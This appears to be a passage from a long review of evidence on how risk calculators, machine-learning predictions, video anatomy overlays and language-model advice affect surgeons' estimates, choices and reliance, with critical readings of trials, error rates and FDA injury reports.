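Sacks and colleagues explain this by noting that surgeons who saw the calculator also gave lower estimates of the risk of not operating, although it estimated only the risk of the operation. If both estimates fall by 11 points, the gap between them stays the same, so the better choice does not change. Lowering the estimate for not operating may have been reasonable, because a low surgical risk suggests a fairly healthy patient, who would probably also cope better without surgery.

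A companion study, *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), supports this account. Surgeons who thought that not operating was very risky were 32.7 percentage points more likely to operate than those who thought it was less risky. If a surgeon's estimate of the risk of not operating fell, this could therefore offset much of the encouragement to operate from a lower surgical risk. Differences in perceived risk and benefit explained 39% of the variation in decisions across the four cases, so surgeons who agreed on every risk and benefit might still disagree substantially about whether to operate.

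The association could also run the other way. A surgeon who has already decided to operate may give risk estimates that suit her decision. In *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* (2025), emergency surgeons similarly said that when they clearly preferred one treatment, they used calculators to persuade the patient or to confirm their own impression. One said, "If you want to stack the deck against surgery, you can use [risk calculators]." In such cases the surgeon has already decided, so improving the estimate would change the conversation with the patient more than the choice of treatment.

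Alternatively, surgeons may act on the gist of a risk, such as "acceptable" or "dangerous", rather than on the percentage. A surgeon might regard both 13% and 24% as acceptable when the alternative is a burst appendix. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* describes a test of this idea by urology researchers, who designed a visual display of risks and tried it on written cases, including prostate cancer. Their later abstract, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, reports that in an earlier randomised experiment such information brought surgeons' numerical estimates closer together without changing their recommendations about surgery. This matches the 2016 result, although the surgeons and diseases were different.

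None of this rules out an effect on some patients. The average could stay the same if some surgeons became more willing to operate and others less, and written cases can't reproduce a conversation with a frightened family. Sacks, Korfage and Farrell (2026), in *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception*, have since studied the question in another close decision, how to monitor a type of pancreatic cyst that can become cancerous.

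Many surgeons rarely look at risk predictions. In *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, a survey in one academic health system, 20.8% of surgeons used online calculators most or all of the time. Lack of time was the main obstacle. Software that fills in the patient's data from the record automatically would remove that obstacle, but it would not sway surgeons who have already made up their minds.

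### Whether the estimates get better

Moving towards a tool's prediction helps only if that prediction is better than the surgeon's own. Researchers usually compare the two using AUROC, the chance that a patient who has a complication was given a higher risk estimate than a patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how patients are ranked, so a surgeon who doubled all her risk estimates would keep the same score.

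MySurgeryRisk, developed in Florida, uses machine learning on hospital records to predict complications. Its developers compared the algorithm with clinical judgement in a 2019 pilot with 20 physicians and 150 cases. In their later study, *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, surgeons predicted complications in 100 cases, saw the algorithm's predictions, and then predicted again.

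The accuracy of the surgeons' first predictions varied greatly by complication. Their AUROC was 0.92 for wound complications and for a long stay in intensive care, but only 0.60 for blood clots in the veins and 0.62 for heart complications. The algorithm predicted blood clots significantly better than the surgeons did. A tool can therefore add little to surgeons' predictions about wounds, and it might be most useful if it highlighted the few risks they judge badly instead of listing all of them. These studies measured risk estimates, so they can't show whether a surgeon who changed her estimate would also have changed her plan.

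The Perioperative ORACLE trial provides stronger evidence because it randomised the assistance. As its protocol, *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, explains, anaesthesia clinicians reviewed operations remotely and predicted complications with or without machine-learning predictions. The researchers expected the assisted clinicians to be more accurate. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction* gives the results:

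| | Without the models | With the models | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Accuracy in predicting death (AUROC) | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Accuracy in predicting kidney injury (AUROC) | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

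The clinicians used the predictions, since they agreed with the models more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This can happen if a model is not much better than the clinicians or misjudges the same patients they do. The result for kidney injury was close to significant (p = 0.06), and its confidence interval includes a gain large enough to be useful. For death, the confidence interval is so wide that the trial could have missed a real benefit or harm.

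*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a 2026 review, attributes the lack of improvement to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. Anchoring can only be part of the explanation, because clinicians changed their kidney injury predictions considerably (agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.79) and still improved little.

The clinicians saw a prediction only after the patient was in the operating theatre, so it could affect only the care during and after surgery. The larger trial that contained ORACLE tested whether remote support improved that care. According to *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia*, alerts and case reviews from the remote team made no difference to adverse outcomes after surgery.

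### Attaching care to the prediction

A risk estimate is more likely to change what happens to a patient if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (2026), written by the model's developers, proposes that a high score could automatically trigger a consultation about nutrition, exercise before surgery or care for an older patient.

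The threshold for "high risk" is set to maximize the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. But failing to prepare a frail patient for major surgery is much worse than an unnecessary talk with a dietitian, so a hospital might reasonably set the threshold lower.

A Danish group, Rosen, Ose and colleagues (2025), put a pathway of this kind into practice and reported it in *Clinical implementation of an AI-based prediction model*. They built a model from registry data on 18,403 patients to predict death within a year of surgery, checked it on 806 others and then used it in the care of 194. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) explains that the model's prediction placed each patient in one of four risk groups. Each group had a preset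 bundle of care, including physical training and nutrition, that was more intensive at higher risk.

| | Standard care | Risk-based pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

About 37 of the 194 patients had severe complications, compared with about 54 expected at the standard-care rate. Readmissions were also lower. University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) credits the AI in its headline, but the comparison can't show that the AI caused the improvement.

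The researchers compared care before and after the change without randomising patients, so other improvements at the hospital could have contributed to the lower complication rates. More importantly, the AI was introduced together with a new programme of care. Exercise and better nutrition might have prevented just as many complications if surgeons had picked the high-risk patients themselves, or if every patient had received them. Nikitaras and colleagues conclude that the study could not separate the tool's effect from that of the care programme. The study included only patients who were going to have surgery, so the lower complication rates are not evidence of better decisions about whether to operate.

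The randomised trial AIDPRO-CRC is designed to isolate the AI's contribution. MedPath's *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer* describes a comparison between patients whose care pathway is determined by AI-assisted risk assessment and patients whose pathway is determined by surgeons' assessment. To limit wishful interpretation, the lead investigator will write two versions of the abstract, one for each possible winner, before learning which group had the AI. FindATrial's *AI-assisted risk-guided perioperative care for colorectal cancer surgery* lists a planned 1,200 patients at seven sites. Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* states that the results will support an application for the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU.

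The trial may be too small to detect a modest benefit. If, for illustration, the AI and the surgeons would put four in five patients on the same pathway, only the remaining fifth could benefit from the AI. Even if severe complications fell by nine percentage points among those patients, the overall difference would be 1.8 points. With 600 patients in each group and a complication rate of about 19%, chance could produce a difference of four points. If the trial finds no difference, the care bundles may still be worthwhile, because surgeons may already be good enough at choosing who needs them.

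### When the advice is about the operation itself

Some AI tools influence the surgeon's decision more directly than a risk score does, because they affect which operation she chooses. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which ten thoracic surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without an AI system that reconstructs the lung in three dimensions. With the system, the surgeons' accuracy in choosing the right procedure improved by 8%, and they made 35% fewer selection errors. The tool changed their choices probably because it showed them anatomy they could check for themselves.

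A retrospective study by Geng and colleagues, also described in that review, examined how often surgeons carried out such plans. Among matched patients due to have a lung segment removed, surgeons performed the planned procedure in 97.3% of cases with AI reconstructions and 80.0% with ordinary scans. Other results during and after surgery were similar. Adherence to the plan is a process measure and doesn't show whether the plan was good.

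For many cancer patients, a team of specialists meets to discuss the case and decide whether to operate. In their review, Nikitaras and colleagues describe one study of such meetings, covering several kinds of cancer, in which AI input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. It is unclear whether these changes were improvements, because the review found too little evidence to say that AI improves the quality of teams' decisions or patients' outcomes.

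Most of the other studies in the review only count how often a language model agrees with the team. In one study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% when the researchers gave the model an assessment of whether surgeons might be able to remove the tumours. The decision to operate depended largely on that assessment, and the model needed someone else to make it. High agreement in a test like this can therefore hide how much of the work clinicians did beforehand.

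### Language models in cardiac surgery

A language model can generate a whole plan and a justification for it. Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, studied how well senior surgeons spot flaws in such plans. Three surgeons wrote 15 difficult cases with reference answers. Five others then judged answers from five language models without knowing which model had produced each one. They rated each answer on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was safe and whether it would benefit the patient. They then saw the reference answers and could change their ratings.

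The surgeons changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. Leon and colleagues conclude that the main problem was "overacceptance", meaning that surgeons approved reasoning that seemed sound but was wrong.

Two of the cases show how this could happen. In one, the task was to choose the size of a ring to repair a leaking mitral valve. Four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm, but the reference answer was 36–38 mm. A ring that is too small can obstruct blood flow out of the heart. The models' answers explained the sizing step by step with references to the anatomy, which made the wrong result look carefully derived. After seeing the reference answer, surgeons withdrew their approval in 27.2% of all ratings for this case.

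The other patient was deteriorating after a Fontan procedure, an operation after which blood flows to the lungs without a heart chamber pumping it there. According to the reference answer, the patient needed more fluid. GPT-4 recommended a diuretic, which removes fluid and could have caused the circulation to collapse. The rest of its analysis was largely correct, so a surgeon reading quickly could have missed the dangerous recommendation.

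The two percentages make the evidence that surgeons are more prone to accept bad reasoning than to reject good reasoning look stronger than it is. Both are shares of all ratings, and the surgeons had said yes far more often than no, so they had more approvals to withdraw. The paper's averages imply that 67% to 86% of the first ratings were yes. If so, the surgeons withdrew about 9% to 11% of their approvals and reversed about 8% to 18% of their rejections, so they may have been just as likely to be wrong when they rejected reasoning as when they approved it. Wrong approvals were still more numerous, and in cardiac surgery they may well be more dangerous.

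It is also unclear how many of the changes corrected a mistake. The five surgeons agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.08, rising to 0.13 after they saw the reference answers). On questions where more than one plan was defensible, some may have deferred to the colleagues who wrote the reference answers. All five models are several generations old. Newer ones may make such errors less often, but a single wrong step in a long, mostly correct argument would be no easier for a surgeon to find.

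The surgeons also made no treatment decisions. They rated the answers without first writing down what they would have done, so the study can't show whether a model's answer would have led any of them to abandon a good plan. A surgeon who had already chosen a 36 mm ring might have noticed at once that 30 mm was wrong. Leon and colleagues recommend that future studies record each surgeon's own assessment before showing the model's.

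## AI guidance during an operation

A surgeon can't easily stop during an operation to record her own answer before she sees the software's, as she could when judging a written plan. Researchers have therefore mostly tested AI overlays on recorded images and video.

### How software outlines anatomy on live video

*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built in London for surgery on tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. The surgeon works through the nose with a camera and opens the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland. A carotid artery, which supplies the brain, runs along each side of the sella. The optic nerves are also close, and a growing tumour can press on them and damage the patient's vision, according to the Pituitary Foundation, a British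 charity.

To build the model, the researchers took 2,157 frames from videos of 110 operations. Two trainee neurosurgeons outlined the sella, the carotid arteries and other structures on the frames, and a consultant checked some of their work. The model learned from these examples to assign each pixel of a new frame to a structure or the background.

In the operating theatre, a computer receives 24 frames a second from the camera. The model labels the pixels, and the software outlines the areas labelled as sella or carotid on a second screen, leaving the main screen unchanged. Using an outline instead of a block of colour keeps the tissue underneath visible, and the outline appears only when the surgeon presses a foot pedal.

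Another pedal brings up a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%". This is the average probability the model gave to the pixels inside its outline, not the percentage of the outline that is right. A model can give high probabilities to the wrong pixels. The score also covers only the region the model marked, so it gives no warning of an artery the model missed.

The processing takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the second screen runs slightly behind the main one. This delay matters little while the camera is still. But if the view were moving at 20 mm a second and software drew an outline from one frame on a picture taken a tenth of a second later, the outline would be 2 mm out of place. The London team used the overlay only to orient themselves just before opening the bone and the membrane beneath it. In one operation, surgeons noticed a lag, probably because the computer had been running through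 two operations in a row.

Blood can cover the edge of a structure, smoke can blur it, and an instrument in front of it can distort the model's outline, as happened in London. Models perform poorly on such images partly because researchers leave them out of the training data. Models also have difficulty with unusual anatomy, since a large tumour or an earlier operation can change the landmarks until they no longer resemble those in the training videos. In a London patient who had already had two operations, the model's outlines of the sella and the carotid were only partly correct.

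A missing outline is harder to interpret than a wrong one, because the surgeon can't tell from the screen whether the artery is outside the picture, behind bone, or in plain view but not recognised by the model.

Some systems start from a scan instead of the live picture. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes one for keyhole joint surgery that the US regulator authorised in July 2026. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's joint from an MRI or CT scan and lays it over the live video. A scan can show structures that the camera can't see, but guidance based on it may be wrong if tissue has moved since the scan.

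### Outlining the sella on still images

Researchers usually score an outline with the Dice score, which measures how much it overlaps with a reference outline:

Dice score = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of the drawn outline + area of the reference outline)

The Dice score is 100% if the outline and the reference coincide and zero if they do not overlap. Suppose the reference covers 100 small squares. A cautious surgeon outlines 60 squares, all inside the reference, and scores 2 × 60 ÷ (60 + 100), or 75%. Her colleague outlines 100 squares, 75 inside the reference and 25 outside, and scores 2 × 75 ÷ (100 + 100), also 75%. If the 25 squares outside the reference lie over the carotid artery, his outline is much more dangerous than hers despite the equal scores.

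*Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024) used this score to test whether an earlier London model helped people find the sella. The 24 participants, all from one hospital, ranged from medical students to experts, with six in each group. They outlined the sella on six still images, then immediately saw the model's outline on top of their own and could redraw theirs.

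| Participants | Dice score alone | Dice score with AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 12.8 |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 8.1 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 4.8 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 1.2 |
| All | 70.7% | 77.5% | 6.7 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches between the columns.)

The model also prevented the worst errors. Without it, eight of the 144 outlines missed the centre of the sella, five of them drawn by students, but none did with it. Preventing these errors probably matters more for safety than improving overlap by a few points, because a surgeon who has misplaced the centre may start opening the bone in the wrong spot.

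Scores for the students' outlines rose on 24 of their 36 images and fell on eight (22.2%), while scores for the experts' outlines rose on 13 and fell on six (16.7%). The experts' scores fell on fewer images, but they also changed on fewer. Among the images where the score changed, it fell in about a third of the experts' cases and a quarter of the students', so there is no sign that the experts were better at recognising a poor suggestion. These counts are small, and they don't fully agree with the paper's separate tally, in which experts altered only 14 outlines.

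The experts may have gained little because they relied too little on the model. They kept their own outline on about three fifths of the images, and with the model's help they scored lower than the students did. The reference standard also seems to be part of the explanation, since students with an AI outline do not know the anatomy better than consultants. Trainees drew the reference outlines and two consultants adjusted them, and the model learned from outlines made in the same way. Anyone who copied the model therefore drew the sella more like that team, much as the Hungarian students moved towards the repository's labels for knee arthritis.

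The edge of the sella is also hard to define because the bone flattens out in places. Khan and colleagues compared the outlines used to make their reference standard and found that two trainees' versions overlapped with a Dice score of 76.4% and the consultants' with 85.2%. The consultants were adjusting existing outlines, which probably made their versions more alike. An expert who scores 73% may have put the edge in a different but defensible place.

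The researchers chose clear images with little blood or mucus. Some of the gain may have come from looking twice, because nobody took a second look without the model.

### Trust when the outline is poor

A later experiment from the same programme used video and included clips on which the model did badly. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (2026), a preprint, randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to one of two versions of the software. Of the 64 who finished the online task, 31 saw a basic version that showed only the outline. The other 33 also received an explanation of the model, earlier publications about it and labels showing how reliable each outline was.

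Everyone outlined the sella in six clips, first alone and then with the option of using the model. The researchers ordered the first five clips so that the model did worse each time. After each outline, the clinicians rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| | Basic version | With explanations and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Median trust, model's best clip | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Median trust, model's worst clip | 3.67 | 3.00 |
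| Median trust, final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Trust fell in both groups as the outlines got worse. Clinicians with the basic version lost 1.33 points between the best and the worst clip, so they could tell something was wrong without explanations or labels. Trust fell a further 0.67 points in the group that had them. Because the second group received several additions at once, the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. The second group still trusted the model less on the final clip, which did not follow the order of declining quality, but this is better calibration only if the outline in that clip deserved the lower rating.

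The extra information did not significantly change how well clinicians outlined the sella on either the best or the worst clip, so this is another case in which trust changed without a significant change in performance. Clinicians had already drawn their own outlines, so those who distrusted the model's could keep theirs, and some may never have intended to use the model's.

One result does suggest a benefit for safety. When the model was inaccurate, the middle half of the Dice scores spanned 7 points in the group with explanations and labels and 21 points in the basic group. The typical clinician did about equally well in both groups, but the extra information may have kept the model from badly misleading some clinicians. One very bad outline is more likely to hurt a patient than a slightly worse average. However, this result came from one of several comparisons, and another team should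 repeat it before anyone relies on it.

Surgeons also have to use an overlay while operating. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* (2026), another preprint, reports a crossover trial of 19 neurosurgeons, 15 of them trainees. They removed tumours from realistic models with and without an AI overlay, at least two weeks apart. Average technical skill scores rose from 17.3 without the overlay to 19.8 with it. Most of the gain came from trainees, as it had with still images, while the four experts scored about the same in both conditions.

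The surgeons' workload scores rose as well, from 22.3 to 26.4. An overlay is one more thing to watch, and a surgeon who is already stretched may have less attention left to check it. The researchers left over-reliance for later work. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, they also asked surgeons how they would like the software to explain its outlines, but used only a single still image. Surgeons might prefer something simpler when the view keeps shifting.

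### The first eight patients

In October 2026 Khan and colleagues published the first results from real pituitary operations. They enrolled eight patients, and the system ran in six. For the other two, the computer failed to start properly because of its boot settings, a fault unrelated to the AI model. One consultant and his team performed all the operations.

Before the trial, the researchers tested the model on 13 operations kept out of its training data. Its Dice score was 86.4% for the sella but only 21.8% for the carotid arteries. It marked 13.6% of the carotid area that the annotators had outlined, and about half of what it marked was carotid. The researchers then retrained it on all the videos and on each new patient, so the version used in the operating theatre may have been better. Still, it would have been a serious mistake for a surgeon to assume that there was no carotid artery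 where the model had not outlined one.

In the first operation, the model outlined part of the carotid region as sella. Surgeons have most reason to fear this error of commission, because it marks an artery as the place to go in. The team noticed the error. They had an unchanged main screen, and at that stage of the operation they normally also use scan-based navigation and a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow. The researchers added carotid outlines to later versions and improved them between sessions, but the outlines still flickered and sometimes missed the artery.

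None of the six patients had a complication during surgery, and video review found no significant distraction of the surgeon. Six operations are far too few to show that the system is safe. If it caused a serious complication in one patient in 20, the chance of seeing none in six operations would still be about 74%. If the rate were 39%, the chance would be 5%.

Assessors who reviewed the videos gave the six AI-assisted operations an average skill score of 27.2 out of 30 during the main stage, compared with 28.6 in earlier operations. The two operations in which the system failed averaged 27, so the lower score was probably due more to the patients, some of whom had large or recurrent tumours, than to the overlay. However, two operations are a very small comparison group.

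The series is more informative about practical problems, such as the start-up fault, the growing lag and the distortion around instruments, which nobody could have discovered from still images on a web page. The series can't show how surgeons rely on the outline, because the researchers deliberately limited that reliance. They kept the overlay off until someone pressed the pedal, and used it as a training aid rather than to decide where to cut. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that they paid more attention to the model's mistakes than to moments when it might have improved a decision.

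### Cutting the wrong duct

Researchers have done more work on overlays for keyhole gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations in general surgery. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct. The common bile duct carries bile from the liver to the gut and must stay intact. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* that major bile duct injuries occur in about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. These injuries can lead to sepsis, repeated surgery and death.

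Their review cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, which attributed 97% mainly to a visual illusion and few to poor technique alone. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, then skilfully frees and cuts it. Inflammation, scarring, bleeding or too much pull on the gallbladder can make the two ducts look alike. A surgeon caught by the illusion may feel no doubt, in which case the precaution of stopping when unsure doesn't protect the patient.

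When removing a gallbladder, surgeons use a standard check called the critical view of safety. Before cutting, they clear away tissue until they can see that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. But they seem to overestimate how often they achieve this view. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the view was recorded as achieved in 72% of cases, but a detailed review of the videos confirmed it in 35.2%.

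An overlay could help when a surgeon is confidently wrong by providing a second reading of the same image. How much it helps depends on whether the software makes different mistakes from the surgeon. If a camera angle makes the common duct look like the cystic duct, a model trained on surgeons' labels of similar images might mislabel it too. The overlay would then make the surgeon more confident in the error. Nobody appears to have measured how often surgeons and overlays make the same mistake on the same image.

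### Marking danger zones

Sonoda and colleagues trained a model to mark an "alert zone" near the bile duct, based on an international guideline on where to begin dissection. They tested it on ten trainee surgeons in Tokyo, most of whom had performed dozens of gallbladder removals. The trainees watched ten-second clips that ended just before the first cut, then judged whether a proposed cutting point was safe. Each trainee saw five clips without the marked zone, then five different clips with it.

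With AI, correct answers rose from 58% to 90% (equivalent to 29 and 45 of 50). They rose from 70% to 92% on a similar task, recognising the true surface of the gallbladder. The paper's discussion section gives the rates without AI as 64% and 62%, so the exact gains are uncertain, but they are large on any of these figures.

The experiment was an easy test for the overlay. The trainees always saw the clips with the marked zone second, after some practice. They had to judge whether a cut would respect a line that the guideline defines, and the overlay drew that line. The researchers also excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, in whom the ducts are hardest to tell apart. They did not include a deliberately misplaced zone, so they couldn't see how many trainees would have followed one.

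The model shows the alert zone in green, which might also cause trouble because many people would read green as permission to cut. Cosma and colleagues advise designers to avoid anything that looks like a green light, because no overlay can rule out a hidden duct.

Their review describes another experiment on recorded operations, in which overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers. Reviewers judged 70% of those changes to be safer, so about 19% of all answers improved and about 8% changed without becoming safer. Some of that 8% may have been harmless, but major injury is so rare in this operation that even a small share of harmful changes could cancel out the benefit.

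The best-known danger-zone system colours safe and unsafe areas. Its scores dropped when researchers tested it outside the place where it was developed. In that test, it marked only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. Its overall accuracy was still 92% because most of each picture belongs to neither zone and is easy to label correctly.

Researchers later ran the same system on old videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons in the injury cases had worked more often outside the zone the model marked as safe, which is some evidence that the zones reflect real risk. But the movements that caused the injuries were spread across safe, unsafe and unmarked areas, so staying within the safe zone would not have prevented all of them.

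In one study that Cosma and colleagues analyse, software searched short clips for the common bile duct with the help of a fluorescent dye. It reported the duct in 465 of the 468 clips that showed it, but also in 25 of the 31 that did not. Its accuracy was 94%, but a surgeon would learn little from it because it reported a duct in nearly every clip.

The review, published in September 2026, examined 39 reports on models for gallbladder surgery. In 24 of them, researchers had tested the model only on recordings from the setting where they developed it. Six involved use in the operating theatre. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. Whether overlays prevent injuries remains unknown, because no study compared patients' outcomes with and without them. The injury is so rare that such a comparison would need a very large number of operations.

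The most advanced project in the review was a system that scores videos in three hospitals. After its introduction, the quality of the critical view improved for 15 of 18 surgeons. However, this is a process measure, the project had no comparison group, and surgeons may take more care when they know that software is scoring their videos. In a separate randomised study of 18 surgeons, AI-supported coaching also increased how often they achieved the critical view. Both projects give advice after the operation, so it can't mislead the surgeon while she is cutting, which is the main danger of an overlay.

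### Injury reports from sinus surgery

The most worrying reports about AI guidance in real operations come from sinus surgery. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. When Acclarent, which sold the system, announced AI features in 2021, the device had been on the market for about three years and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

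According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, and in another a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two more had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing and claim that the AI contributed. One lawsuit alleges that the company accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

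All of these reports are unconfirmed, and Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It told Reuters that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and the injuries.

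Reports rose sharply, from eight to 100, but the injury rate can't be calculated because the number of operations is unknown. Eight reports in about three years is fewer than three a year, while 100 in about four years is 25 a year. If the number of reports per operation had stayed the same, surgeons would have had to use the system about nine times as often to produce this increase. Other factors may well have contributed. News of a lawsuit can prompt hospitals to report older problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

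It is also unclear whether the AI was at fault. The company says machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. A tracking error could therefore have caused some of the injuries even if the AI worked correctly.

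Even if the AI did give wrong guidance, the reports could not show that surgeons relied on it too much. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, where the instrument really was, and what the surgeon would have done without the system. The surgeon might have followed the screen despite seeing landmarks that contradicted it, followed it because blood hid the landmarks and she had nothing better to go on, or ignored it and made the mistake herself. An injury report would look much the same in all three cases.

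The lawsuits provide only limited evidence. In one, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is accurate, the surgeon misjudged his position, but that does not show whether the screen misled him or whether anything he could see should have made him suspicious. The same surgeon performed both operations and had been a paid consultant to the company, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about how surgeons generally use the system.

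For AI devices more broadly, a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 linked 60 FDA-authorised devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules.

A recall shows that a manufacturer found something to correct, but not that a patient was hurt or that the AI component was the cause. Reuters made a similar distinction when it counted reports to the FDA. It found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the agency's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

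The timing of the recalls still matters for how much surgeons rely on a device. In its first year, they have had little chance to learn where it tends to fail, and they may take its authorisation as a sign of thorough testing. The FDA does not require tests on patients for most AI devices. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that manufacturers instead cite devices already on the market, which may contain no AI.

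## Displays, explanations and procedures meant to improve reliance

If a device reaches the operating theatre with little testing on patients, its safety depends partly on whether surgeons notice its mistakes. Developers and researchers have tried to help clinicians catch such mistakes with confidence signals, explanations, training and rules about who answers first. A good remedy should lead clinicians to accept fewer wrong recommendations without making them reject more right ones. Researchers need to report these two results separately, because a remedy that only makes clinicians warier of all recommendations improves the first and worsens the second.

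The invented example used earlier shows how wariness can reduce a tool's benefit. Among 1,000 cases, the tool could correct 180 of a clinician's mistakes and mislead her in 80 cases she would have got right alone. At the rates from the CORA experiment, she accepts 116 corrections and abandons 28 right answers, a net gain of 88 correct cases. If the hospital added a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and this made her half as willing to accept any advice that contradicts her, she would accept 58 corrections and abandon 14 right answers, halving the net gain to 44.

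| | Corrections accepted | Right answers abandoned | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 116 | 28 | +87 |
| General warning that halves acceptance of all advice | 58 | 14 | +44 |
| Signal that halves acceptance of wrong advice only | 116 | 14 | +102 |

(The first row comes to 87 rather than 88 because all the figures are rounded.)

With the warning, the clinician keeps 14 right answers she would otherwise have changed but misses 58 corrections she would otherwise have made, so the tool's net benefit falls by half. Halving her acceptance of all advice would help only if the tool had been doing more harm than good.

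*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations could raise clinicians' trust in a tool, but some clinicians then trusted its wrong recommendations. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, although the studies disagreed about this. The reviewers recommend that researchers help clinicians rely on advice only when reliance is warranted, rather than try to increase trust in general.

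### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A confidence signal could improve reliance by helping clinicians see which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

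The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two nudges, which are prompts meant to influence a decision without restricting it. These were a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and a numerical rating of the recommendation, with a coloured light.

According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 60% would average 77% and produce a red light.

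Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In their abstract, Qazi and colleagues don't report separate effects for wrong and right advice. The trial mainly aimed to improve reasoning on cases where the advice was wrong, so a benefit there is plausible, but readers can't tell from the single figure whether the physicians also rejected more good advice.

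If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, the physicians might have gained 15.2 points on the three cases with wrong recommendations and lost nothing on the other three, or they might have gained 20 points and lost 4.8. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points, while the second would lower it by about 3.6.

The planted errors may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in a hospital. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the rating models, one of which was GPT-5.1 itself, had a good chance of detecting the errors. But when errors aren't planted, models trained on similar text may make the same ones, and the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A physician would then probably be more confident in that diagnosis than if she had seen no light.

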